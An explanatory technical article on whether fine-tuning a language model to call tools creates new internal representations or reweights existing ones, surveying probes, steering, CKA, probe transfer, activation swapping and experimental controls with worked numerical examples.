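# Does fine-tuning a language model to use a tool create a new internal representation or reweight an old one?

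## What could change inside a model that learns to use a tool

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. In tool use, or function calling, the model writes a request in an agreed format and ordinary software carries it out. This allows tasks that text alone can't do, such as checking the weather or sending an email.

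Some models request a tool only occasionally, even when the task clearly needs one. Developers can train them further until they request tools reliably when needed. This training might add an internal state that the model did not have before, or it might keep the existing states and change how often one of them occurs, how strong it gets, or what it leads to. The difference matters to anyone who examines a model's internals, for instance to catch a risky tool call before it happens, because a detector built before this training may not work afterward.

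### How a model writes a tool call

The prompt begins with a list of tools. Each entry gives a function's name, a short description, and the names and types of its arguments, usually in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. The example in Hugging Face's *Tool use* guide is a function that returns the current temperature at a location. When a user asks about Paris, the model writes a line of JSON with the function's name, "Paris, France" as the location and Celsius as the unit. The model cannot run the function, so the programmer's code reads that line, runs the function and adds the result (22, in the example) to the conversation. The model then writes a sentence for the user. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines the same loop formally, with each call as a pair of a tool name and arguments, and allows the loop to repeat several times before the final answer.

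Model families format tool calls differently. According to *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, the prompt instructs the model to put each call between an opening and a closing marker. Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* describes a different opening marker and a different notation after it. The opening marker is useful to researchers because, as Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Qwen3 outputs it as its first token if and only if it is going to call a tool. The choice between calling and answering therefore depends on whether the marker is the most probable token at that position.

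Gong and colleagues also tested how parts of the prompt affect tool calls. With the whole prompt in place and a neutral verb in the request (*consider*, *handle*), Qwen3-8B opened a call with an average probability of 0.85. When they deleted the part that shows what a call should look like, the probability fell below one in a million. A low call rate can therefore result from the prompt, and comparisons between models have to account for this. Even when the model answers in plain text, the marker that opens a call has some probability. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) tracks the logarithm of that probability in Qwen3-4B across factual questions about more and less famous subjects.

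### Reading and changing a hidden state

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At every layer it holds one vector per token, a list of thousands of numbers, and the blocks of the next layer add to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. Attention blocks add information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token's vector at a time. For tool calls, the hidden state of interest is usually at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer from it.

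A direction is a fixed vector d in the same space. If d has length 1, the inner product d·h measures how far a hidden state h extends along d, and is called the projection of h on d. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break it into two claims: the size of the projection gives the intensity of the concept, and a combination of concepts is the sum of their vectors. They report that the strong version, that every concept is represented this way, is false for some models. The weak version, that some concepts are, has a fair amount of evidence and is enough for the present question.

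One way to find a direction is to average. Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb. *Write* gets a tool call, *discuss* gets a text answer. They subtracted the second hidden state from the first and took the mean of the difference over 300 pairs:

μ = (1/N) Σ (h_call − h_text)

*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a tool vector for each tool by averaging hidden states over two or three requests that need that tool. A tool vector concerns which tool the model names, whereas a tool-call vector is a direction for whether the model calls a tool at all. A model could have good tool vectors and still rarely make a call.

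A linear probe is a classifier that finds a direction by learning a vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive when, say, a tool call follows, where h is the model's hidden state. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes one probe for the model's upcoming action and another for whether the question needs a tool. On arithmetic problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions, the action probe reached a Matthews correlation of 0.4 or more (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) across many layers and token positions in nearly every model.

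A probe detects a correlation. Wu and colleagues could predict which tool a request needed from the model's hidden state, but a separate sentence encoder that saw only the text of the request did about as well. The information in the hidden state might therefore reflect what the request is about and have no effect on the call. To identify causes, researchers have to intervene while the model runs.

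Steering is the simplest intervention. It replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the strength, and lets the model continue. Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tool vectors and switched the call to the tool they chose in 56–78% of the tool pairs they tested, depending on the model. Such a result shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without steering.

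Activation patching stays closer to the model's own behavior because it copies a state that the model produced on another prompt. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an internal vector, and pastes it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output moves from Paris towards Rome, the vector carries information that distinguishes the two countries. This test can't detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

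The remaining method, the sparse autoencoder, looks for directions without anyone naming the concept first. It is a small two-layer network that learns a long list of candidate features and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The list can be long because a network seems able to represent more features than its hidden state has numbers, provided that few are active at once. A crosscoder does the same for two models jointly. The approximation loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's internal states at one point in the network with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. They also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on pre-training text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while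 those trained on chat text had one. A feature can therefore be missing from an autoencoder's list but present in the model, which matters when comparing models.

### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token of an enormous and varied body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, laid out in a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is. Developers may then fine-tune the model on a narrower behaviour, such as tool use. The *starting model* is the exact checkpoint (saved version of the weights) from which a given fine-tuning run begins.

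Instruction tuning is usually a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict finished examples token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Many pipelines use both. Tulu-3, which has public checkpoints for its training stages, started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), its developers applied supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples, then a method that learns from preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

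Either kind of training can update all the weights or use low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer applies W + BA. If the product has rank 8, the adapter can change the layer's output along only eight directions. This limit doesn't rule out a new representation, because a new direction for tool calls would need a rank of only 1.

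### Base model and starting model

Suppose a developer takes a chat model that uses a calculator on some sums and fine-tunes it to use the calculator on all of them. We can compare the result with the original chat model or with the base model it was trained from, which had no instruction tuning.

Whether training on the tool created a new representation depends on whether the starting model, the one that this training began from, already had it. A direction for tool calls that is in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model could easily have come from earlier instruction tuning. Finding the direction in the base model is more informative, because then neither stage had to create it from nothing, though one should still check that instruction tuning didn't damage or move it.

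Several starting models for later training can come from the same base model. *MidTool* (2026) begins with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and trains two branches of each. One branch goes straight to supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 tool-use examples, while the other first trains on additional tool data. Both may then continue to reinforcement learning. To find out what reinforcement learning changed, a researcher has to compare the final model with the supervised model from the same branch.

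Prompt format also complicates comparison with a base model. According to Qwen's documentation, its base models do not know the chat template, so one may behave poorly in that template only because the format is unfamiliar. Gupta and colleagues showed that format can mislead such comparisons in a study of a behaviour other than tool use, giving up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In chat format, tuned models seemed more prone to this than their base models in four of six families. When they gave both models the same questions as plain text, the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four.

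Tool calls behave similarly. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, gave eight base models a light harness, meaning a simple system prompt and a more forgiving program for reading their calls. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, average success on a single attempt rose from 5.6% to 15.6%. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49%. Nobody had touched the weights. (On another benchmark, ACEBench, where these models already managed 44% on a single attempt, the harness made no real difference.)

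A model labelled "base" may already have been trained on tool calls. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pre-training and instruction tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include instruction-formatted text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models in which this stage uses 39 billion tokens of recorded agent work, with about 30 million tool calls already in the chat template. The paper says that pre-training corpora usually contain almost no such data. A checkpoint taken after such a stage has had no instruction tuning, but it has been trained on more tool calls than most fine-tuning runs would include. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen 3 4B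 writes tool calls well, even without being given the beginning of the answer, but they leave open which stage of training builds the mechanism. When a base model's training data are undisclosed, occasional tool calls are poor evidence that the ability arose from ordinary text.

### Reweighting, rewiring and new representations

For simplicity, we can assume that the starting model calls a tool whenever d·h exceeds a threshold θ. Earlier layers produce the projection and later layers act on it. Training could then work in at least three ways.

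Fine-tuning could leave the direction d in place and change how strongly activations project onto it. In this case, which we call reweighting, the state might arise on more prompts, or more strongly on the same ones, while later layers respond to it exactly as before.

In rewiring, the projection stays the same but the response to it changes. The simplest example is a lower θ. In an actual network, an attention head in a later layer might start to respond to d, or a feed-forward block might stop cancelling d's effect.

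Training could also make calls depend on a new representation, a direction e that neither varied with calling nor caused it in the starting model. Every vector was already available in the activation space, so e is new only in its connection with calls. If a direction already rose and fell with the starting model's occasional calls without causing them, and training made later layers act on it, the change counts as rewiring, because the starting model had the signal but didn't use it.

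Researchers lean towards the view that fine-tuning reuses old representations. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) summarises a series of earlier studies as raising the suspicion that fine-tuning forms only "thin wrappers" around what pre-training built. New features are still possible in principle. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a very small kind of network, fine-tuning can add a feature that pre-training never supplied while keeping the old features intact, and that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the dimension of the problem. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), also a theoretical paper, treats the question as a matter of degree and includes experiments in which the new task shares all, half or none of its features with pre-training.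 Neither theoretical paper establishes how often large language models reuse old features or learn new ones.

We also can't tell from behaviour alone whether fine-tuning created a new representation or reweighted an old one. Oh and colleagues discuss the sharpening hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning amplifies a few rewarded behaviours the base model already has and suppresses the rest. Their evidence is about outputs. On simulated shopping tasks, for example, tuning Gemma 4 31B raised the share of tasks it solved on all 128 attempts from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. A model that goes from calling a tool occasionally to calling it often will look sharpened in this sense, whatever happened to its hidden states.

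### The same behaviour from different internals

For example, a starting model might call a tool when its projection on d exceeds 3. On prompts that need a tool, the projection follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The threshold is then one standard deviation above the mean, so the model calls the tool on about 16% of these prompts.

Suppose three copies of this model are trained by different methods until each calls the tool on 84% of the same prompts. Counting calls cannot distinguish the copies, but they differ internally. In the first, the mean projection on d rises from 2 to 4, which puts the threshold one standard deviation below the mean. In the second, the mean stays at 2 and the threshold falls to 1, which has the same effect. In the third, calls depend on a new direction e instead of d, and the projection on e has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, with a threshold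 of 3.

Suppose a probe fitted on the starting model predicts a call when the projection on d exceeds 3, and the same probe is applied unchanged to each copy. One measure of its performance is accuracy, the share of prompts it classifies correctly. Another is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with a call has a higher projection than a randomly chosen prompt without one. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the third copy, assume for now that d keeps its old distribution and is statistically independent of e.

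| Model | Mean on d | Calls when | Actual calls | Probe predicts a call | Probe correct | AUROC of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | d·h > 3 | 16% | 16% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 4 | d·h > 3 | 84% | 84% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Rewiring | 2 | d·h > 1 | 84% | 16% | 32% | 1.0 |
| New representation | 2 | e·h > 3 | 84% | 16% | 27% | 0.5 |

After reweighting, the old probe works perfectly. After rewiring, its accuracy is 32%, because its cut-off is still a projection of 3 when 1 is now enough. The projections still rank the prompts correctly, so moving the cut-off to 1 fixes the probe completely. With a new representation, accuracy is 27% and no cut-off helps. Someone who reported only accuracy would conclude in the last two cases that the old direction had become useless, which would be wrong for rewiring.

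Steering each copy by subtracting 2 from its projection on d as it runs returns the reweighted and rewired copies to a 16% call rate. The rewired copy's mean is now 0, against a threshold of 1. The third copy still calls the tool 84% of the time. Steering therefore identifies the copy with the new direction but can't distinguish the other two, although the average projection without steering can tell those two apart.

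The assumption that d and e are unrelated is probably too strong, since both respond to requests that need a tool, and training may well build e from the same clues that feed d. If the two projections have a correlation of 0.5 in the third copy, the AUROC of d is about 0.76, even though d has no influence on the calls. A probe that carries over moderately well is therefore compatible with a new representation that is correlated with the old one.

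Mixtures are possible too, and there is no reason to expect training to avoid them. The mean on d could rise to 3 while the threshold falls to 2, which again gives 84%. The old probe would then predict a call on half the prompts and be right on 66%. A model that adds two signals together and calls when d·h + e·h exceeds 3 is harder to tell apart from a rewired one. Suppose d keeps its mean of 2 and the new direction e contributes exactly 2 on every prompt that needs a tool. On those prompts, a probe on d gives the same readings as it does after rewiring, including the AUROC of 1. Only removing e would reveal the difference, because the call rate would fall back to 16% in the mixed model and stay at 84% in the rewired one.

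## How to test whether two models share a representation

The direction d, the threshold and the new direction e were given in the example above, but with a real model a researcher has to estimate them. To do this, the researcher can use the hidden states of the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, along with a record of which prompts led each model to call the tool. The researcher can also change either model's states while it runs.

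### Why a good probe on the fine-tuned model settles little

An obvious first step is to fit a linear probe on the fine-tuned model and check whether it predicts tool calls. Near the output it nearly always will, because of the way the model chooses a token. The last layer gives each token i the score w_i·h + b_i, where h is the final hidden state, w_i is a vector of output weights for that token and b_i is a constant (zero in many models). If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the marker c that opens a tool call appears exactly when, for every other token i,

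(w_c − w_i)·h + (b_c − b_i) > 0

Each inequality confines h to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) describes the hidden states that favour a given token as an intersection of half-spaces, and uses this to look for tokens that can never come first.

The final hidden states that lead to a call therefore lie in one flat-sided region, and those that lead to text lie outside it. A single plane can't always separate the two groups perfectly, but it usually comes close because text answers tend to begin with one of a few words. If "The" were the only alternative to the marker, the difference between the two tokens' output weights would separate the groups without error, and you could compute that difference without running the model.

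At the last layer, even a probe that transfers perfectly between the two models is weak evidence of a shared representation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no answers, explains that the output layer computes the next token from the final state of the last prompt token, and that a linear probe takes the same vector, or an earlier version of it, as input. This applies to the starting model as well as the fine-tuned one, so if fine-tuning leaves the output weights nearly unchanged, the same direction works in both, whatever else fine-tuning changed.

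A probe is more informative some way before the output, and the right place depends on both the layer and the token. Gong and colleagues copied states, layer by layer, from prompts that trigger a tool call into matched prompts that don't. In early layers of Qwen3-8B, replacing the state at the verb (*write* or *discuss*) switched the answer. In later layers, the state at the final token of the prompt had to be replaced instead. An early-layer probe on the final token would therefore be in the wrong place, while one on the verb would succeed but might only be detecting the word.

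In very late layers, the direction for the model's next action is nearly perpendicular to the direction for whether the question needs a tool, according to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. A probe on these layers can therefore predict tool calls well without revealing anything about how the model represents the need for a tool.

What a probe's result shows also depends on the label the probe is trained to predict. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), linear probes predicted whether a task needed a tool before the models had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. This result doesn't show whether the signal affects the models' tool calls or when in training it arose. Finding out when it arose requires a comparison with an earlier checkpoint.

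### Comparing all hidden states at once

The broadest comparison uses every hidden state and no labels. Let X be a table with one row per prompt, containing the starting model's hidden states at one layer, and let Y be the same table for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting the average from each column, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula amounts to computing how similar each prompt is to every other prompt, separately in each model, and then comparing the two tables of similarities. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between those tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

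In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Rotating all the hidden states or multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. They argue that this sensitivity is necessary. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 4,096 numbers. With only 300 prompts, some invertible linear transformation turns almost any set of 300 states into any other, so a measure that ignores all such transformations would give every pair of models the same score.

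Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation (or reflection) Q that brings one table as close as possible to the other:

minimise ‖XQ − Y‖, solved by Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY

The remaining distance measures how much the two models differ beyond a rotation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) covers a looser version that allows any linear transformation, fitted by least squares. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting during fine-tuning, gives a local form of CKA that counts only pairs of prompts that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models.

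A fine-tuned model and its starting model share a coordinate system, so their hidden states can also be compared directly, without a transformation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between two models' hidden states on each prompt. For some checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning, the average was 0.9998 or more. Tsatsos left these out of the main study because a model that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe survives change. This comparison is worth making before any finer tests.

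Measures of overall similarity, such as CKA, are poor at detecting a single new direction. Suppose the starting model's states vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions. Fine-tuning keeps all of them and adds a 101st that is independent of the rest and just as strong. This new direction alone determines whether the model calls a tool. With enough prompts, CKA comes to √(100/101), or about 0.995. Most readers would probably take that score to mean that nothing changed, even though fine-tuning created a new representation that controls tool use.

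A high CKA score also doesn't guarantee that a particular direction in one model has a counterpart in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared 11 instruction-tuned models from five families. Halfway through the layers, the average CKA was 0.84, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the prompts so that they no longer matched between models. Yet a direction transferred between these models could lose half its effect, as described below.

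### The angle between two directions

To ask about tool calls specifically, one can compute a tool-call vector in each model, say d_s in the starting model and d_f in the fine-tuned one, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = d_s·d_f / (‖d_s‖ ‖d_f‖)

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√n in n dimensions, which is 0.022 for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. A cosine of 0.5 is more than 22 standard deviations above zero, even though the angle is 60°.

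However, the measured tool-call vector can be closer to the old direction d than a random direction would be, even if d has no effect on the calls. In the copy of the model described earlier, calls depend only on e, but the projections on d and e have a correlation of 0.5 because both respond to the same clues. If d and e are perpendicular and the projections have the same spread, prompts with a call also have higher projections on d, by half as much as on e. The measured tool-call vector therefore includes a component along d, and its cosine with d is 0.5/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.45.

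Estimation error can make identical directions look different. Suppose that call and text prompts differ by 3 standard deviations along one direction, with equal noise in all 2,048 dimensions. With 100 prompts of each kind, two estimates from separate prompts in *the same model* would have a cosine of only about 0.18. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 0.69. Noise in real models is less evenly spread, so the problem is probably milder, but a researcher should still split the prompts in half and compute the cosine between the two estimates within one model. A cosine between models means little without this baseline. The comparison between models should also use separate prompts for each, since estimates from the same prompts share some error, which makes them look too similar.

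The units matter too. Hidden states contain a few coordinates with enormous values, and these can dominate the cosine. For one pair of models, Tsatsos found that the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts went into the estimate. Dividing every coordinate in both models by the starting model's standard deviation removed most of this instability. (Each model's own standard deviations gave nearly the same answer, but strictly speaking they put the two directions in different coordinate systems.)

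### Applying one model's probe to the other

Probe transfer measures how useful the starting model's direction still is after fine-tuning. The researcher fits a linear probe on the starting model, then applies the probe and any scaling learned with it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. A second linear probe, fitted on the fine-tuned model, shows how well such a probe can perform on that model.

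The relation between angle and performance is simple if the noise is equal in all directions. Assume that in the fine-tuned model the average states for call and text prompts are 3 noise standard deviations apart. Projecting them on a direction at an angle θ shrinks the distance between the averages to 3 cos θ and leaves the noise at 1. The difference between the scores of a random call prompt and a random text prompt has mean 3 cos θ and standard deviation √2, and AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

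AUROC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.98 at a cosine of 1, 0.86 at 0.5 and 0.66 at 0.2. A random direction with a cosine of 0.022 gets 0.52.

In this example, the transferred probe reaches an AUROC of 0.86 even though its direction is 60° from the right one and captures only half the separation. Good transfer therefore does not prove that the direction is identical. Tsatsos suggests converting each AUROC into a separation, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and dividing the transferred probe's separation by that of the model's own probe. Here the ratio is one half, which is more informative than the drop in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86. In practice the ratio need not equal cos θ, since real noise isn't equal in all directions, and in Tsatsos's distilled models it was somewhat higher than cos θ.

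It helps to report the probe's accuracy with both the old cut-off and a refitted one. Suppose text prompts have an average projection of 0 in both models, and call prompts average 3 in the starting model. A cut-off of 1.5 classifies 93% of each kind correctly. If the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.5, the fine-tuned model's call prompts average 1.5 on the old direction, so the probe misses half of them. Moving the cut-off to 0.75 raises accuracy to only 77% on both kinds. After pure rewiring, a new cut-off is enough to restore accuracy, so a loss that remains after refitting suggests a change of direction or a new signal alongside the old one.

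A more direct test of whether training created something new is the reverse transfer, which applies the fine-tuned model's probe to the starting model. If the representation is new, the probe should be close to chance at predicting when the starting model calls the tool. The starting model calls it only occasionally, so the test needs enough calls to measure an AUROC. The label also has to be whether the starting model actually called the tool, because a probe that only detects the topic could score well if the label were whether the request needs a tool.

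### Transfer through a learned map

Models with different widths or separate training histories don't share coordinates, so the direction has to pass through a map first. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts one model's hidden states from the other's on the same prompts, using ridge regression:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the entries of W small. The map then turns the first model's direction δ into δW. To measure how well a carried direction works, they calculated

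R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

where E_native is the effect of the second model's own direction, E_carried is the effect of the one brought over and E_0 is the result without intervention. Their main test was a direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, R was 54%. It rose to 102% once the training prompts also included harmful and harmless instructions, without labels. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%.

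A failed transfer may therefore result from the prompts used to fit the map. If those prompts never vary along δ, ridge regression has no evidence about where to send it and maps it to roughly zero. Armstrong and colleagues quantify this with a coverage score,

c = ‖δ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX‖ / ‖δ‖

which is close to 1 when the prompts vary strongly along δ. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. For tool calls, the prompts used for fitting should include the full list of tools and requests that do and don't lead to a call.

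Successful transfer through a linear map doesn't prove that the starting model already had the fine-tuned model's representation. Suppose fine-tuning builds e from clues that the starting model already represented, such as the topic of the request. A linear map can learn to turn those clues into e, so the transfer would work very well even though e is new and the starting model never used the clues to make a call. Since the two models share coordinates, it makes sense to try the direction without a map first. If it works only with a map, the information was in the starting model, but not in the same direction.

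### Steering with the other model's direction

So far, every test except the refusal experiment has relied on correlations. Steering tests causes. Gong and colleagues measure how much of the normal difference between call and text prompts a vector μ can produce. If z is the average score of the marker that opens a call, then

sufficiency = (z_text+μ − z_text) / (z_call − z_text)

necessity = (z_call − z_call−μ) / (z_call − z_text)

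A sufficiency of 1 means that adding μ to text prompts raises the marker's score to its level on call prompts. A necessity of 1 means that subtracting μ from call prompts removes the whole difference in score.

These measures can be applied to two models by taking μ from one and running the prompts through the other. If the starting model's vector changes tool calls in the fine-tuned model, the old direction still has an effect there. If the fine-tuned model's vector produces tool calls in the starting model, later layers could already act on it before fine-tuning, so the direction is not new in the sense used here. A failure is harder to interpret because the vector may be too weak or in the wrong layer. Checking first that each vector works in the model it came from addresses this.

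As with probes, the last layer is a bad place for this test, because adding the marker's output weights to the final hidden state raises the marker's score in any model. Wu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing their steering vectors, layer by layer, with a direction built only from the output weights of the tool names. A steering vector that does no better than this direction may have bypassed the computation that normally determines the model's choice.

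Steering can also separate reweighting from rewiring, which probe transfer and cosines do poorly. Instead of adding a fixed amount, the researcher sets the projection on a unit-length d to a chosen value t in both models:

h ← h + (t − d·h) d

The experimenter then counts tool calls at each value of t. In the example from the previous section, setting the projection to 2 produces no calls in the starting model or the reweighted copy, where the threshold is 3, but produces calls on every prompt in the rewired copy, where the threshold is 1. Real curves of calls against t would be smoother, but the reweighted copy's curve would still match the starting model's, while the rewired copy's would be shifted.

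Removing a direction is weaker evidence about what a model needs, because the same information may lie along several directions. If it does, the model still calls the tool after one is removed. The title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) states this limitation and suggests the remedy, which is to fit a new probe to the altered states and see whether any of the information is left.

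### Swapping states between models

The most direct test for the present question copies a whole hidden state from one model into the other. The researcher runs both models on the same prompt up to layer l, replaces one model's states with the other's, and lets its later layers finish the computation. No one has to estimate a direction first, and the state comes from an actual run rather than from an arbitrary addition. (Between unrelated models the state has to pass through a map. Armstrong and colleagues did this to measure how much the swap disturbed the next-token probabilities.)

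The three copies from the previous section each call the tool on 84% of the prompts that need it, compared with 16% for the starting model. After reweighting, putting the fine-tuned model's states into the starting model's later layers still produces calls on 84% of prompts, because fine-tuning didn't change those layers. Putting the starting model's states into the fine-tuned model's later layers produces calls on 16%. After rewiring, the first swap gives 16% and the second gives 84%.

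If calls depend on a new direction e, putting the fine-tuned model's states into the starting model gives a call rate of only 16%, because the starting model's later layers don't respond to e. The opposite swap gives almost no calls, assuming that projections on e stay near zero in the starting model. In this case, the behaviour needs both the fine-tuned model's earlier layers, which write the signal, and its later layers, which respond to it.

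The result depends on the layer where the swap is made. If fine-tuning changed only layer 20, a swap after layer 15 leaves the change in the later half and looks like rewiring, while a swap after layer 25 puts it in the earlier half and looks like reweighting. Both readings are valid, because changing how layer 20 responds to its input also changes its output. A researcher should repeat the swap at every layer and report where the effect moves from the later half to the earlier half.

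The swap should also cover every token of the prompt. Attention in later layers draws on earlier tokens, so replacing only the last token's state leaves a mixture of states from both models. If the model then makes no tool calls, the cause may be that the earlier tokens' states were not replaced, or that later layers respond badly to states that did not occur in their training. Swapping states between the starting model and a version fine-tuned on something unrelated shows how much disruption to expect from the swap itself.

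### Controls

Probes can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the probe could get right only by memorising words. They define

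selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, concludes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe used the relevant structure or something spurious. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method's assumption that random labels cannot be encoded in the hidden state. If the hidden state identifies the word, accuracy on the control depends on the hidden state as well as the probe.

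For tool calls, the minimum control is to shuffle the labels of individual prompts. The control should score 50% on new prompts because there is nothing general to learn, and a higher score means the procedure leaks information. *Refit the Probe* ran this check on a two-way task, with ten shuffles over three separately trained sets of models, and the control averages stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. A harder control assigns random labels to whole topics or tools. Tsatsos did something close to this by dividing eight groups of prompts into two sets in all 35 possible ways and adding three labels based on surface features such as prompt length. The resulting 38 directions show how far an arbitrary direction moves during training, and so provide a better baseline than a random vector.

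If a text encoder given only the request, like the one Wu and colleagues used, predicts calls as well as the transferred probe, the transfer may show only that both models represent the topic. The prompts should therefore include requests on the same topic that differ in whether the model calls the tool.

Both models should also receive the same prompt template. Wu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between a base model and its instruction-tuned version when each used its own template, and a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to training. However, a shared template can take some models out of their usual format. Tsatsos gave every model plain text, including the instruction-tuned ones, which normally use a chat format. Where possible, researchers should therefore repeat the test with each model's own template.

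Differences in call rate also complicate the comparison. In our example, a probe that always predicts "no call" is right on 84% of prompts for the starting model and 16% for the fine-tuned model. Using equal numbers of call and text prompts corrects this imbalance, but the prompts may still differ in kind. After training, the few requests that still get a text answer may be the ones that obviously need no tool, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. One remedy is to compare the models only on prompts where both act alike, then separately test the prompts where only the fine-tuned model calls. Another is to raise the starting model's call rate by changing its system prompt, with no training, and check whether its hidden states change in the same way as under fine-tuning.

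Results from a single fine-tuning run may be accidental. Repeating the training with a different random seed shows how much two versions differ when they share a starting model and data. Armstrong and colleagues' five seeds don't test this, because they only change the prompts or random controls for a fixed model. If one training run reuses d and another builds e, neither result holds for the training method in general.

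Steering tests need random vectors of the same length as controls, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb the output. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, at 1.5 times the normal strength, the tool-call vector stopped every call, but a random vector stopped 16.2%. Armstrong and colleagues also compare against a random direction perpendicular to the real one and a random direction sent through the same map. In an earlier study they cite, transferring a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families changed the target models' behaviour, but random and perpendicular directions changed it about as much.

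### What each hypothesis predicts

The table applies when training made only one kind of change, the tests use middle layers, and the controls above found no problems. Mixed changes give intermediate results. "Old direction" means the starting model's direction for tool calls, and "tuned direction" means the fine-tuned model's.

| Test | Reweighting | Rewiring | New representation |
|---|---|---|---|
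| Probe fitted on the fine-tuned model | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| CKA between the models | High | High | Often high |
| Cosine between old and tuned directions | As high as between two estimates in one model | As high as between two estimates in one model | Near zero, or moderate if the signals are correlated |
| Old probe on the fine-tuned model, same cut-off | Accurate | Misses many calls | Misses many calls |
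| Old probe on the fine-tuned model, new cut-off | As good as the model's own probe | As good as the model's own probe | Worse than the model's own probe, possibly guessing |
| Tuned probe on the starting model's calls | Ranks them well | Ranks them well | Close to guessing |
| Average projection on the old direction | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the signals are correlated |
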